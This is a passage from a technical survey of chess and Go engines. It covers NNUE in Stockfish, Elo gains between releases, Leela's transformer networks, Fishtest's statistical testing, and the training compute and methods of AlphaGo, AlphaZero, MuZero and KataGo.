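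NNUE is fast partly because updating the first layer after an ordinary move takes one-fifteenth as many operations as recomputing it. Multiplying every input by its weights would take 21 million multiplications, and skipping the inputs that are zero already reduces this by a factor of about 1,400. The later layers need 17,440 multiplications after any move. If every operation counts equally, updating reduces a whole evaluation from 32,800 operations to 18,464, or by 44%, though real timings differ because processors handle many small whole numbers at once. The design puts 10.5 million weights in the first layer, where updates take few operations, and fewer than 18,000 in all the others. An evaluation by the Leela network mentioned above takes hundreds of thousands of times as much arithmetic as one by NNUE.

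The first networks learned to predict the score that Stockfish's hand-written evaluation gave after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* (2021) describes NNUE as a multiplier of search depth because a single evaluation by the network approximates a score that the old engine could compute only by searching.

### The gain from NNUE

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a test of 60,000 fast games between the engine with the network and the engine without it. The network version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points with a margin of error of about 2. In a second test with twice the time and eight processor threads, it led by 89 points. The network roughly halved the engine's speed, to about 50 million positions a second in an example from Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, so its lead would have been larger if both versions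 had searched the same number of positions.

Developers tuned Stockfish 12 further before releasing it. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 Elo points. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found that this was the largest gain between successive versions from 2015 to 2023.

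| Release | Compared with | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 6 (2015) | Stockfish 5 | 50 |
| Stockfish 7 (2016) | Stockfish 6 | 60 |
| Stockfish 11 (January 2020) | Stockfish 10 | 50 |
| Stockfish 12 (September 2020) | Stockfish 11 | about 130 |
| Stockfish 15 (2022) | Stockfish 14 | 36 |
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | Stockfish 15 | up to 50 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | Stockfish 16 | about 46 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 |

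Most of these figures come from matches between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate gaps. The last figure compares version 18 with version 17, but Stockfish 17.1 had already gained up to 20 points over version 17, so version 18 is about 26 points ahead of 17.1. Much of the gain in version 18 came from new network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 was out by November 2026, when Chaudhuri (2026) used it to review a blitz game in *Levon Aronian vs Wesley So*.

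From August 2020, Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation in positions where one side had a large material advantage, because it was faster than the network and the network's extra accuracy mattered less there. This gained about 20 points. The Chessprogramming wiki lists its removal under Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, but the developers deleted the code some weeks after that release.

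The source of the training examples also changed. Stockfish 14 (2021) learned from billions of positions supplied by the Leela project, and the training of Stockfish 18 drew on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. Some of Stockfish's improvement therefore comes from training compute, which Leela's volunteers supplied with their graphics processors and which no chess rating list records. A match between two versions of Stockfish on the same computer holds play-time compute fixed but not training compute, so gains from training compute look like better software.

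### Transformers and chess without search

Leela's own networks have also improved. The early ones were convolutional, meaning that each layer combines the information on a square with that on neighbouring squares, so information takes several layers to cross the board. Newer ones are transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which every square can draw on every other square at each layer. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) added a component that adjusts these connections to the position. For example, a bishop can affect the squares on its diagonals more than other nearby squares.

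In 2,000-game matches at three speeds, Leela was consistently more than 100 rating points stronger with this transformer than with a convolutional network of about the same size. Without search, the gap was 278 points. The ratings come from different pools, but one would expect search to narrow the gap, since it corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes.

A good evaluation can also be accurate in positions where search fails. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion nodes and still evaluated itself as 7 points ahead, and its evaluation stayed above 3 for over 100 moves. The game ended in a draw. A transformer given the position put the probability of a draw at 76% without any search.

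Some researchers have removed the search entirely. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion examples and used 8,864 days of processor time. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program evaluates every legal move once and picks the best.

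The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it rated 2299, almost 600 points lower. The teacher in this experiment, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, rated 2713 against programs, so the network had learned much of what a short search finds, but far from all of it.

Monroe and colleagues matched this playing strength with far less compute.

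| Program (no tree search) | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Leela convolutional network, policy only | 2096 | 12.5 billion |
| Leela transformer, policy only | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Leela transformer, evaluating every legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |

The Leela transformer has a higher rating than the older program and uses 1/56 of the compute per move, mostly because it runs its network once and plays the move with the highest probability. The older program runs its network about 20 times per move, once for each legal move. Per run, the Leela transformer uses 2.8 times less compute. The design doesn't account for all of that reduction, because the two networks were trained with different teachers. In a controlled comparison on the same data, the new component let a small network match a standard one with about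 60% of the compute, a reduction by a factor of 1.7.

### Tournament results

Each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends with a 100-game match called the superfinal. Leela won Season 17, then lost the Season 18 superfinal to Stockfish by 46.5 to 53.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish regained the title in mid-2020, before it adopted NNUE, so NNUE was not the reason. Stockfish has won every season since. In Season 28 (2025) it beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, it beat Reckless, a newer engine, by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

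Leela has done better in TCEC's shorter events. With transformer networks, it won the eleventh Cup and the sixth and seventh Swiss tournaments, though Stockfish has won all five Cups and both Swiss tournaments since. A poster in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) pointed out that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the league stage of Season 29. Another replied that this was too few games to be meaningful.

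A score of 57.5 to 42.5 corresponds to a gap of 53 Elo points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a gap of 208 points on the CCRL rating list in April 2026, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Hardware probably explains part of the difference, because TCEC gives Leela very powerful graphics processors. There is no neutral way to compare engines that need different kinds of chip, because equalising the chips' price, electricity use or amount of arithmetic would each give a different gap.

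### How Fishtest accepts a change

Most of Stockfish's progress comes from small changes worth a point or two each. The developers test them on Fishtest, a system that runs games on volunteers' computers. According to Monroe and colleagues, Fishtest uses thousands of processor cores and tests more than 10,000 proposed improvements a year.

Small gains take many games to detect. The 60,000-game test of NNUE had a margin of error of 2.1 points, which was small enough to confirm a gain of 93 points but too large to detect a gain of 1. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The tester chooses two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 0 points or that it is worth 2. After each batch of games, Fishtest divides the probability of the results under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, and takes the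 natural logarithm. The change passes if this value reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, or 95/5, these limits keep the chance of passing a change worth 0 points, or of failing one worth 2, to about 5% each.

Without draws, a player who is 2 points stronger should win 50.29% of games, so each win adds 0.00574 to the total and each loss subtracts 0.00577. A change that really is worth 2 points would need about 160,000 games on average to pass. Real tests are usually shorter because draws reduce the noise, as does playing each opening twice with colours reversed.

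A change that passes in fast games must normally pass again in slower ones. If the chance of a false pass is 5% each time, 25 out of 10,000 worthless changes will pass both tests. These do little harm to the engine, but adding up the measured gains of accepted changes would overstate its progress, because lucky results are more likely to pass. Separate matches against an old release avoid this problem.

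### What the testing effort buys

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, used Fishtest's records to ask how far more research effort speeds up progress. In *Estimating Idea Production* they fitted an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is Stockfish's software efficiency, calculated from its Elo gains, and I is the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day. The exponent λ measures how much extra testing speeds up progress, β measures how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves, and θ is a constant. The estimate uses 255 measurements of A between 2013 and 2024 and allows for random jumps like the one in 2020.

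The best fit was λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476. At these values, doubling the number of tests would raise the rate of progress by 31%, while a tenfold rise in efficiency would cut it to a third of its previous level. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, was 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If testing grows by 10% a year for long enough, efficiency should end up growing by about 8% a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives a ratio of 2.4 instead, but this assumes that progress has already settled into its long-run pace.

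There is decent statistical evidence that testing has some effect (p = 0.004), and a model that included testing predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better than one without it. But the researchers acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain, because people may put more effort into an engine that seems promising. The number of tests on Fishtest is also an incomplete measure of effort. It leaves out some of the most important work behind Stockfish, since NNUE came from shogi and many of the training positions came from Leela.

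The largest uncertainty is in A. Epoch calculated it with the formula given earlier, whose constant of 142.987 means that each doubling of compute adds 99 Elo points. At that rate, Stockfish 18's gain of 46 points is equivalent to using 1.4 times as much compute. In the Stockfish 8 experiment described earlier, however, the last doubling added only 14 points, which would make the same gain equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute.

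| Elo gained per doubling of compute | Stockfish 18 over 17 (46 points) | Stockfish 12 over 11 (130 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (Epoch's constant) | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 1.9 times | 6 times |
| 30 | 2.9 times | 20 times |
| 14 | 10 times | 620 times |

The true gain per doubling of compute could easily be 0 or 40 points rather than 14. If it is 40, the 46 points equal only 2.2 times the compute, and if it is 0, no amount of extra compute could give Stockfish 17 the same gain.

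Epoch's estimate of the returns to testing depends on this conversion. If each doubling is worth half as many points, the same Elo history implies twice as many doublings of efficiency, which halves β and doubles the estimated returns, λ/β. With 50 points per doubling, the estimate is about 1.6 rather than 0.825, and with 14 points it is 5.8. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty.

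## Methods and training compute from AlphaGo to MuZero

Alpha-beta search needs a reasonable evaluation function, and nobody managed to write one for Go. A chess program can begin by adding up the values of the pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight that ends fifty moves later. Go also branches faster, with about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each side, compared with 400 in chess.

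### Monte Carlo tree search before 2016

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, replaces the evaluation with the results of quick practice games. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through a tree of stored positions until it reaches a new one. The program adds the new position to the tree and finishes the game with a rollout, in which a simple rule quickly chooses moves for both sides. It then adds the result to the record of every move on the path. After thousands of simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

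Each rollout ends in a win or a loss, so a win rate estimated from 100 rollouts is typically off by about 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a move that wins 52% of the time from one that wins 50% takes several thousand rollouts of each. If the rule used to choose moves during rollouts chooses bad ones in some kind of fight, extra rollouts don't fix the error, because the average converges to the wrong win rate.

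Programmers compensated with knowledge of Go. They wrote patterns for choosing moves in both the rollouts and the tree, and stopped their programs from filling in their own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive). Such programs reached a strong amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017). Two earlier programs that learned a value function from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level.

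### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and rollouts and added two convolutional networks. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. During a search, the policy network concentrated the simulations on likely moves, and AlphaGo evaluated each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout.

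The first version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which had larger networks, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Its value network was trained on fast games played by the whole program, including search, instead of games played by the policy network alone.

At each stored position s, AlphaGo and its successors follow the move a with the highest value of

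Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a from position s, P(s,a) is the probability the network gives that move, N(s,a) is the number of visits to it, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Here is an invented position with three moves and c = 1.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Total |
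|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.085 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.3 | 29 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The next simulation follows C, although C has the worst average, because one visit is little evidence. If C keeps returning 0.40, its total drops below A's after three more visits and the search goes back to A. The search therefore checks a move with a low probability from the network briefly, and visits it more only if the results are good.

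### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero removed the human games, the rollouts and the handcrafted inputs. A single network takes the stones on the board and the recent history as input, and outputs move probabilities p and a value v. The main addition was to put the search inside the training loop, so that the network learns from the results of the search.

One cycle of training works as follows.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most visited move. Some random noise in the probabilities at the start of each search makes sure that it occasionally tries unlikely moves.
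2. For every position, the program stores the search probabilities π, which come from the visit counts, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Meanwhile the learning program draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights to predict π and z better.
4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of self-play games.

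Step 3 adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave a value of 0.2 to a position that the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is a sum over all moves and is smallest when p equals π. The third penalizes large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its examples. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

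Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search finds a strong continuation and makes 60% of its visits there. Training then moves the network's probability towards 0.6. If there is only one other move, reaching 0.6 cuts the second term of the loss from 1.05 to 0.67. The next search of a similar position starts from the better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead. This works because the search plays much better than the network alone. The final network was rated 3,055 when it always played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search.

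The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

Learning without human games, which gave AlphaGo Zero its name, probably wasn't the main reason it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network added over 600 Elo points. Residual networks came from image recognition, and they add the input of each block of layers back to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more points. The total gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points.

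AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method but started from human games and kept the handcrafted inputs and rollouts from earlier versions. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017 and was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher still, but without matched training runs it is hard to tell how much of that gain came from dropping the human games. The best evidence for self-play is a separate experiment in which a network of the same design learned only from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training.

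### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go, mostly by removing what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had made eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. AlphaZero stopped doing this because chess pawns only move forwards. It predicted an average result instead of a chance of winning, because chess and shogi have draws. It also dropped the 400-game test and always used the latest network for self-play. The three games shared nearly all their settings, but each had its own network, trained from scratch.

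The AlphaZero paper has two published versions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., December 2017) reported a 100-game chess match against Stockfish 8 with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of 100 Elo points. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al.) reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a lead of only 52 points. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a leading shogi program.

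AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind's researchers suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up the tree. Those errors can't be a serious obstacle, because Stockfish has since done very well with a neural network inside alpha-beta search. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

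### MuZero

AlphaZero's search still relied on ordinary program code for the rules of the game. For each move the search considered, such as a bishop capture, this code worked out the new position, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced this code with a learned model.

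MuZero has three networks. The first turns the board and its recent history into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state. The third produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. A search looks ahead by applying the second network repeatedly, without constructing a board.

The learning program takes a position from a self-play game, feeds in the next five moves the players made, and compares the predictions after each move with the search probabilities and the final result. The hidden state has to hold only what these predictions need, so it need not describe the pieces. Outside the search, the game itself still supplies the legal moves in the current position and the result. Inside the search tree, MuZero can consider an illegal move or continue past the end of the game, but it learns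 to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Both programs used 800 simulations per move, but MuZero's networks had 16 residual blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. MuZero's learned model also remained accurate in longer searches, matching AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go at 10 seconds per move even though it had trained on searches of about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero to plan where no simulator is available, and they tested this on Atari games.

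### Published times, chips and ratings

The table gives DeepMind's own figures. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and v1, v2 and v3 are successive generations. Dashes mark figures not reported in the AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero papers.

| Version | Training time for Go | Chips generating games | Chips updating the network | Chips in play | Strength in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
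| AlphaGo Fan | – | – | – | 176 GPUs | 3,144 Elo |
| AlphaGo Lee | several months | – | – | 48 TPUs | 3,739 Elo |
| AlphaGo Master | about 33 days | – | – | 4 TPUs | 4,858 Elo |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days | – | 64 GPUs | 4 TPUs | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | – | 64 GPUs | 4 TPUs | 5,185 Elo |
| AlphaZero, 2017 paper | 34 hours | 5,000 TPU v1 | 64 TPU v2 | 4 TPUs | won 60% against 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
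| AlphaZero, 2018 paper | 13 days | 5,000 TPU v1 | 16 TPU v2 | 4 TPU v1 | won 61% against 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | – | 1,000 TPU v3 | 16 TPU v3 | – | slightly above AlphaZero |

The four ratings come from one tournament played at five seconds per move. AlphaGo Master's approximate training time comes from a footnote in the 2017 AlphaZero paper, which gives it as about 100 times the 8 hours AlphaZero needed to surpass AlphaGo Lee.

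The largest gap in the table is the number of chips that generated AlphaGo Zero's games. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates it from other figures in the paper. At an average of 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take 414 million seconds of play. To finish in three days, 1,595 machines must have been playing at once. The post assumes that each had 4 TPUs, like the machine AlphaGo Zero used in matches, which gives 6,380 TPUs and a rental cost of about $3 million.

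The same calculation for AlphaZero suggests that 4 TPUs per game is an overestimate. AlphaZero played 21 million Go games in 34 hours at 0.2 seconds per move, which requires about 7,200 games at once. It had 5,000 TPUs for these games, or less than one per game. If AlphaGo Zero's self-play was similar, it needed fewer than 1,600 TPUs.

### Estimates of training compute

DeepMind's papers don't give total training compute in FLOP, so the totals people cite are outsiders' estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The paper estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0055 petaflop/s-days to train, and that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much. That is about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

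OpenAI used two methods to estimate training compute. One counts the operations in the network and multiplies by the number of times it runs. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually a third. OpenAI's post gives worked examples for other systems but not for AlphaGo Zero. The calculation below applies the first method to AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

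- A residual block has two convolutional layers. On a 19 × 19 board, each layer takes 19 × 19 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 213 million multiplications, each with an addition. Forty blocks therefore take about 34 billion operations.
- Self-play ran the network about once per simulation. At 211 moves per game, 29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 34 billion operations = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Learning used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Adjusting the weights roughly triples the work for each position, so the total is 3.1 million × 2,048 × 34 billion × 3 = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

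The self-play figure is probably too high, because AlphaGo Zero resigned lost games early and didn't need the network for finished positions. Even so, self-play took hundreds of times as much compute as learning, so it matters a lot that the paper omits the self-play chips. For the 64 GPUs that the paper does mention, the second method gives about 7 × 10^20 FLOP over 40 days if each GPU could do 10 trillion operations a second. That agrees well with the count for learning but leaves out more than 99% of the total compute.

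| Training run | Estimate from | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | the count above | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | the same count with 20 blocks | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero | OpenAI's ratio to AlphaGo Zero | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours | the same count with 20 blocks | 6.0 × 10^22 |

Other estimates fall in the same range. A comment in the forum thread *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It reports that they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that no other model reached a similar scale until a Google language model in 2020.

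OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *AI models* defines its best category of estimate, “Confident”, as accurate within a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* notes that OpenAI also used “FLOP” loosely, counting every addition or multiplication alike, whatever its numerical precision.

### The estimated saving from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

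Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimate that AlphaZero needed 8 times less training compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same strength in Go. They multiply two factors. OpenAI's figures put AlphaZero's full training at 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9.

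An eightfold saving over about a year means efficiency doubled every four months. Hernandez and Brown warn that this describes one research group over a short period and shouldn't be compared directly with their longer trends.

A more serious problem is that the two factors probably refer to different versions of AlphaGo Zero. The charts in both AlphaZero papers compare AlphaZero with the 3-day version, so AlphaZero presumably caught up with that version at 390,000 steps. But OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is five times the operation count for the 3-day run, and within a factor of about two of the count for the 40-day run. If that figure is for the 40-day run, the calculation compares the compute used to train the stronger program with the compute needed to match the weaker one.

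AlphaZero shows no compute saving over AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run alone. Both programs had 20 blocks, so if their games were equally long, self-play compute is proportional to games × simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, for a product of 7.8 billion. By step 390,000 of its 34-hour run, AlphaZero had played about 11.7 million games with 800 simulations per move, for a product of 9.4 billion. It therefore used about 20% more compute to reach the same strength. This is plausible because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use symmetry to get eight times as many training examples.

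Hernandez and Brown cite the 2018 paper for AlphaZero. If the 390,000 steps come from that paper's 13-day run, AlphaZero used even more compute, since it would have needed 5,000 TPUs for about a week, compared with 19 hours in the shorter run. The factor of 8 is weak evidence of algorithmic progress until OpenAI publishes its calculation and shows which AlphaGo Zero run it meant.

### Why the series isn't an efficiency trend

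DeepMind built AlphaGo to beat the best human players, AlphaGo Zero to learn without human games, AlphaZero to play several games with one method, and MuZero to plan without being given the rules. None of these programs was an attempt to match its predecessor's strength with as little compute as possible, so a successful step could leave training compute unchanged or even increase it.

The two AlphaZero runs show how little one can learn about the method from the compute figures. Both lasted 700,000 steps and used 5,000 TPUs for self-play, but the second took nine times as long. AlphaZero scored 60% against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero after the first run and 61% after the second. The second run took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, compared with 8 for the first, so its lower step count (74,000 instead of 165,000) does not show a gain in efficiency.

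The hardware used during play is also hard to compare. Between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, the number of TPUs fell from 48 to 4 while the rating rose by 1,446 points, so playing certainly became much more efficient. But part of that gain came from using more compute for training, and the networks grew from 12 convolutional layers to about 80. Counts of AlphaGo's hardware also differ between sources. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used 75 times as many processors against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. Deep Blue had 30 main chips, so that would be 2,250 processors, far more than the 48 TPUs that DeepMind lists for the same match.

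The opponents changed too. The Elo ratings end with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. AlphaZero did not play that version in either paper, and MuZero's Go rating comes from games against AlphaZero. To measure efficiency, a researcher would have to keep the game, opponents and chips fixed and change one part of the method at a time. The developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, later came much closer to this.

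## Cheaper self-play training and scaling laws in board games

After DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, other groups built open versions of the method. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks and then beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Leela Zero did the same over several years on GPUs lent by volunteers. KataGo, a third open program, also started from random play, but its developer, David Wu, aimed to train it with less computation.

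### KataGo against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), KataGo's main training run took 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF's took about 74 GPU-years on the same GPU model, 53 times as much. KataGo also ended up slightly stronger, scoring between 60% and 64% against ELF in three 400-game matches with different time settings, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points.

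Wu also compared the programs by the number of times they ran their networks during self-play, giving more weight to runs of larger networks. The reduction was again about 50-fold, so it can't come mainly from KataGo's code using each chip more efficiently.

Compared with Leela Zero, KataGo reduced computation by a factor of only about 10, and this estimate is rougher. Bugs in Leela Zero's early training made it look less efficient. On the other hand, it learned partly from games played by ELF's networks, whose computation Wu left out, and its final network was twice as deep as KataGo's. The factor of 50 therefore depends a good deal on how inefficient ELF was. ELF's developers wanted to reproduce DeepMind's result, and the comparison uses only their final network, so it doesn't show whether ELF had come close to that strength much earlier.

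### What each technique added

Each self-play game gives the network many positions from which to learn good moves, but only one result from which to learn who is winning. Short searches would produce more games, and so more results, for the same compute, but they rarely improve on the network's own choice of move, so the policy would hardly get better. KataGo therefore mixes long and short searches. For most of the run, it used 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and 200 on the rest, and trained only on positions from the long searches.

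In a 200-move game, this takes 80,000 simulations instead of the 200,000 needed to search every move fully. For the same compute, KataGo gets 2.5 times as many game results but fully searches only 125 positions instead of 200.

The second technique deals with exploration. AlphaZero's random noise brings unlikely moves into the search, but the search often drops a good one after a single poor evaluation. KataGo forces a minimum number of simulations (Wu calls them playouts) on each move it has tried:

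minimum = √(2 × P × N),

where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least four or five out of 1,000. Most of these moves are bad, and the network shouldn't learn to play them, so KataGo removes the forced simulations from the training target unless the search found that the move was good.

Global pooling, a change to the network architecture, takes the average and maximum of each feature over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. Information from distant parts of the board then doesn't have to pass through many convolutional layers. This helps with ko fights, in which a player has to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing a stone.

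KataGo's remaining techniques give the network additional prediction targets and inputs. The network predicts the opponent's next move, the final score, and who will own each point of the board at the end. If a player loses because one corner group died, the ownership of each point shows which part of the position the network misjudged, which the result alone doesn't. The inputs include facts that a Go player would compute, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a forced chase across the board).

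Wu measured these contributions by training for about two days with one technique removed each time. The last column shows how much longer the full version would have taken if it had learned as slowly as the version without that technique.

| Technique removed | Type | Elo lost | Increase in training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying search effort | general | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and their removal from the target | general | 53 | 1.25 times |
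| Global pooling | general | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 times |

The general techniques multiply to a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to 2.6, for a total of 9.1. Wu argues that predicting the parts of a result should help in any game whose result has parts. Counting that technique as general would raise the general factor to 5.9 and lower the Go-specific one to 1.55. Multiplying the factors assumes that each technique helps equally with or without the others.

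The ablations explain a factor of 9.1 out of 50, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. KataGo's shorter searches probably matter too. It averaged 400 simulations per move for most of its run, against ELF's 1,600, and the ablations didn't test fixed searches longer than 600.

KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days. By Wu's measure of compute, the first network used 1/24 as much per position as the last. Running the largest network from the start for the same number of positions would have taken about 51 days instead of 19, or 2.7 times as long. The actual saving was probably smaller, since a large network learns more from each game and makes better use of a GPU.

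### Learning from two simulations per move

Shortening the searches in self-play reduces training compute, most of which goes on search, but below some length the search can make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A network assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three moves, and only the third wins. Sampling a move from these probabilities wins 20% of the time. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable moves never tries the winning one, so it wins 0% of the time, and a network trained to copy it would get worse.

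Their method, Gumbel MuZero, randomly draws the moves to examine, without repeats, according to the network's probabilities. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and takes the moves with the highest totals. In the example, two draws include the winning move 49% of the time. The program then adds a term for each move's value to the same totals and plays the move with the highest result. Danihelka and colleagues prove that if the values are right, this choice is on average at least as good as the network's own.

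With more simulations, the program eliminates moves in rounds. Given 200 simulations and 16 moves, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations, divides each round equally among the remaining moves, and then drops the worse half of those moves.

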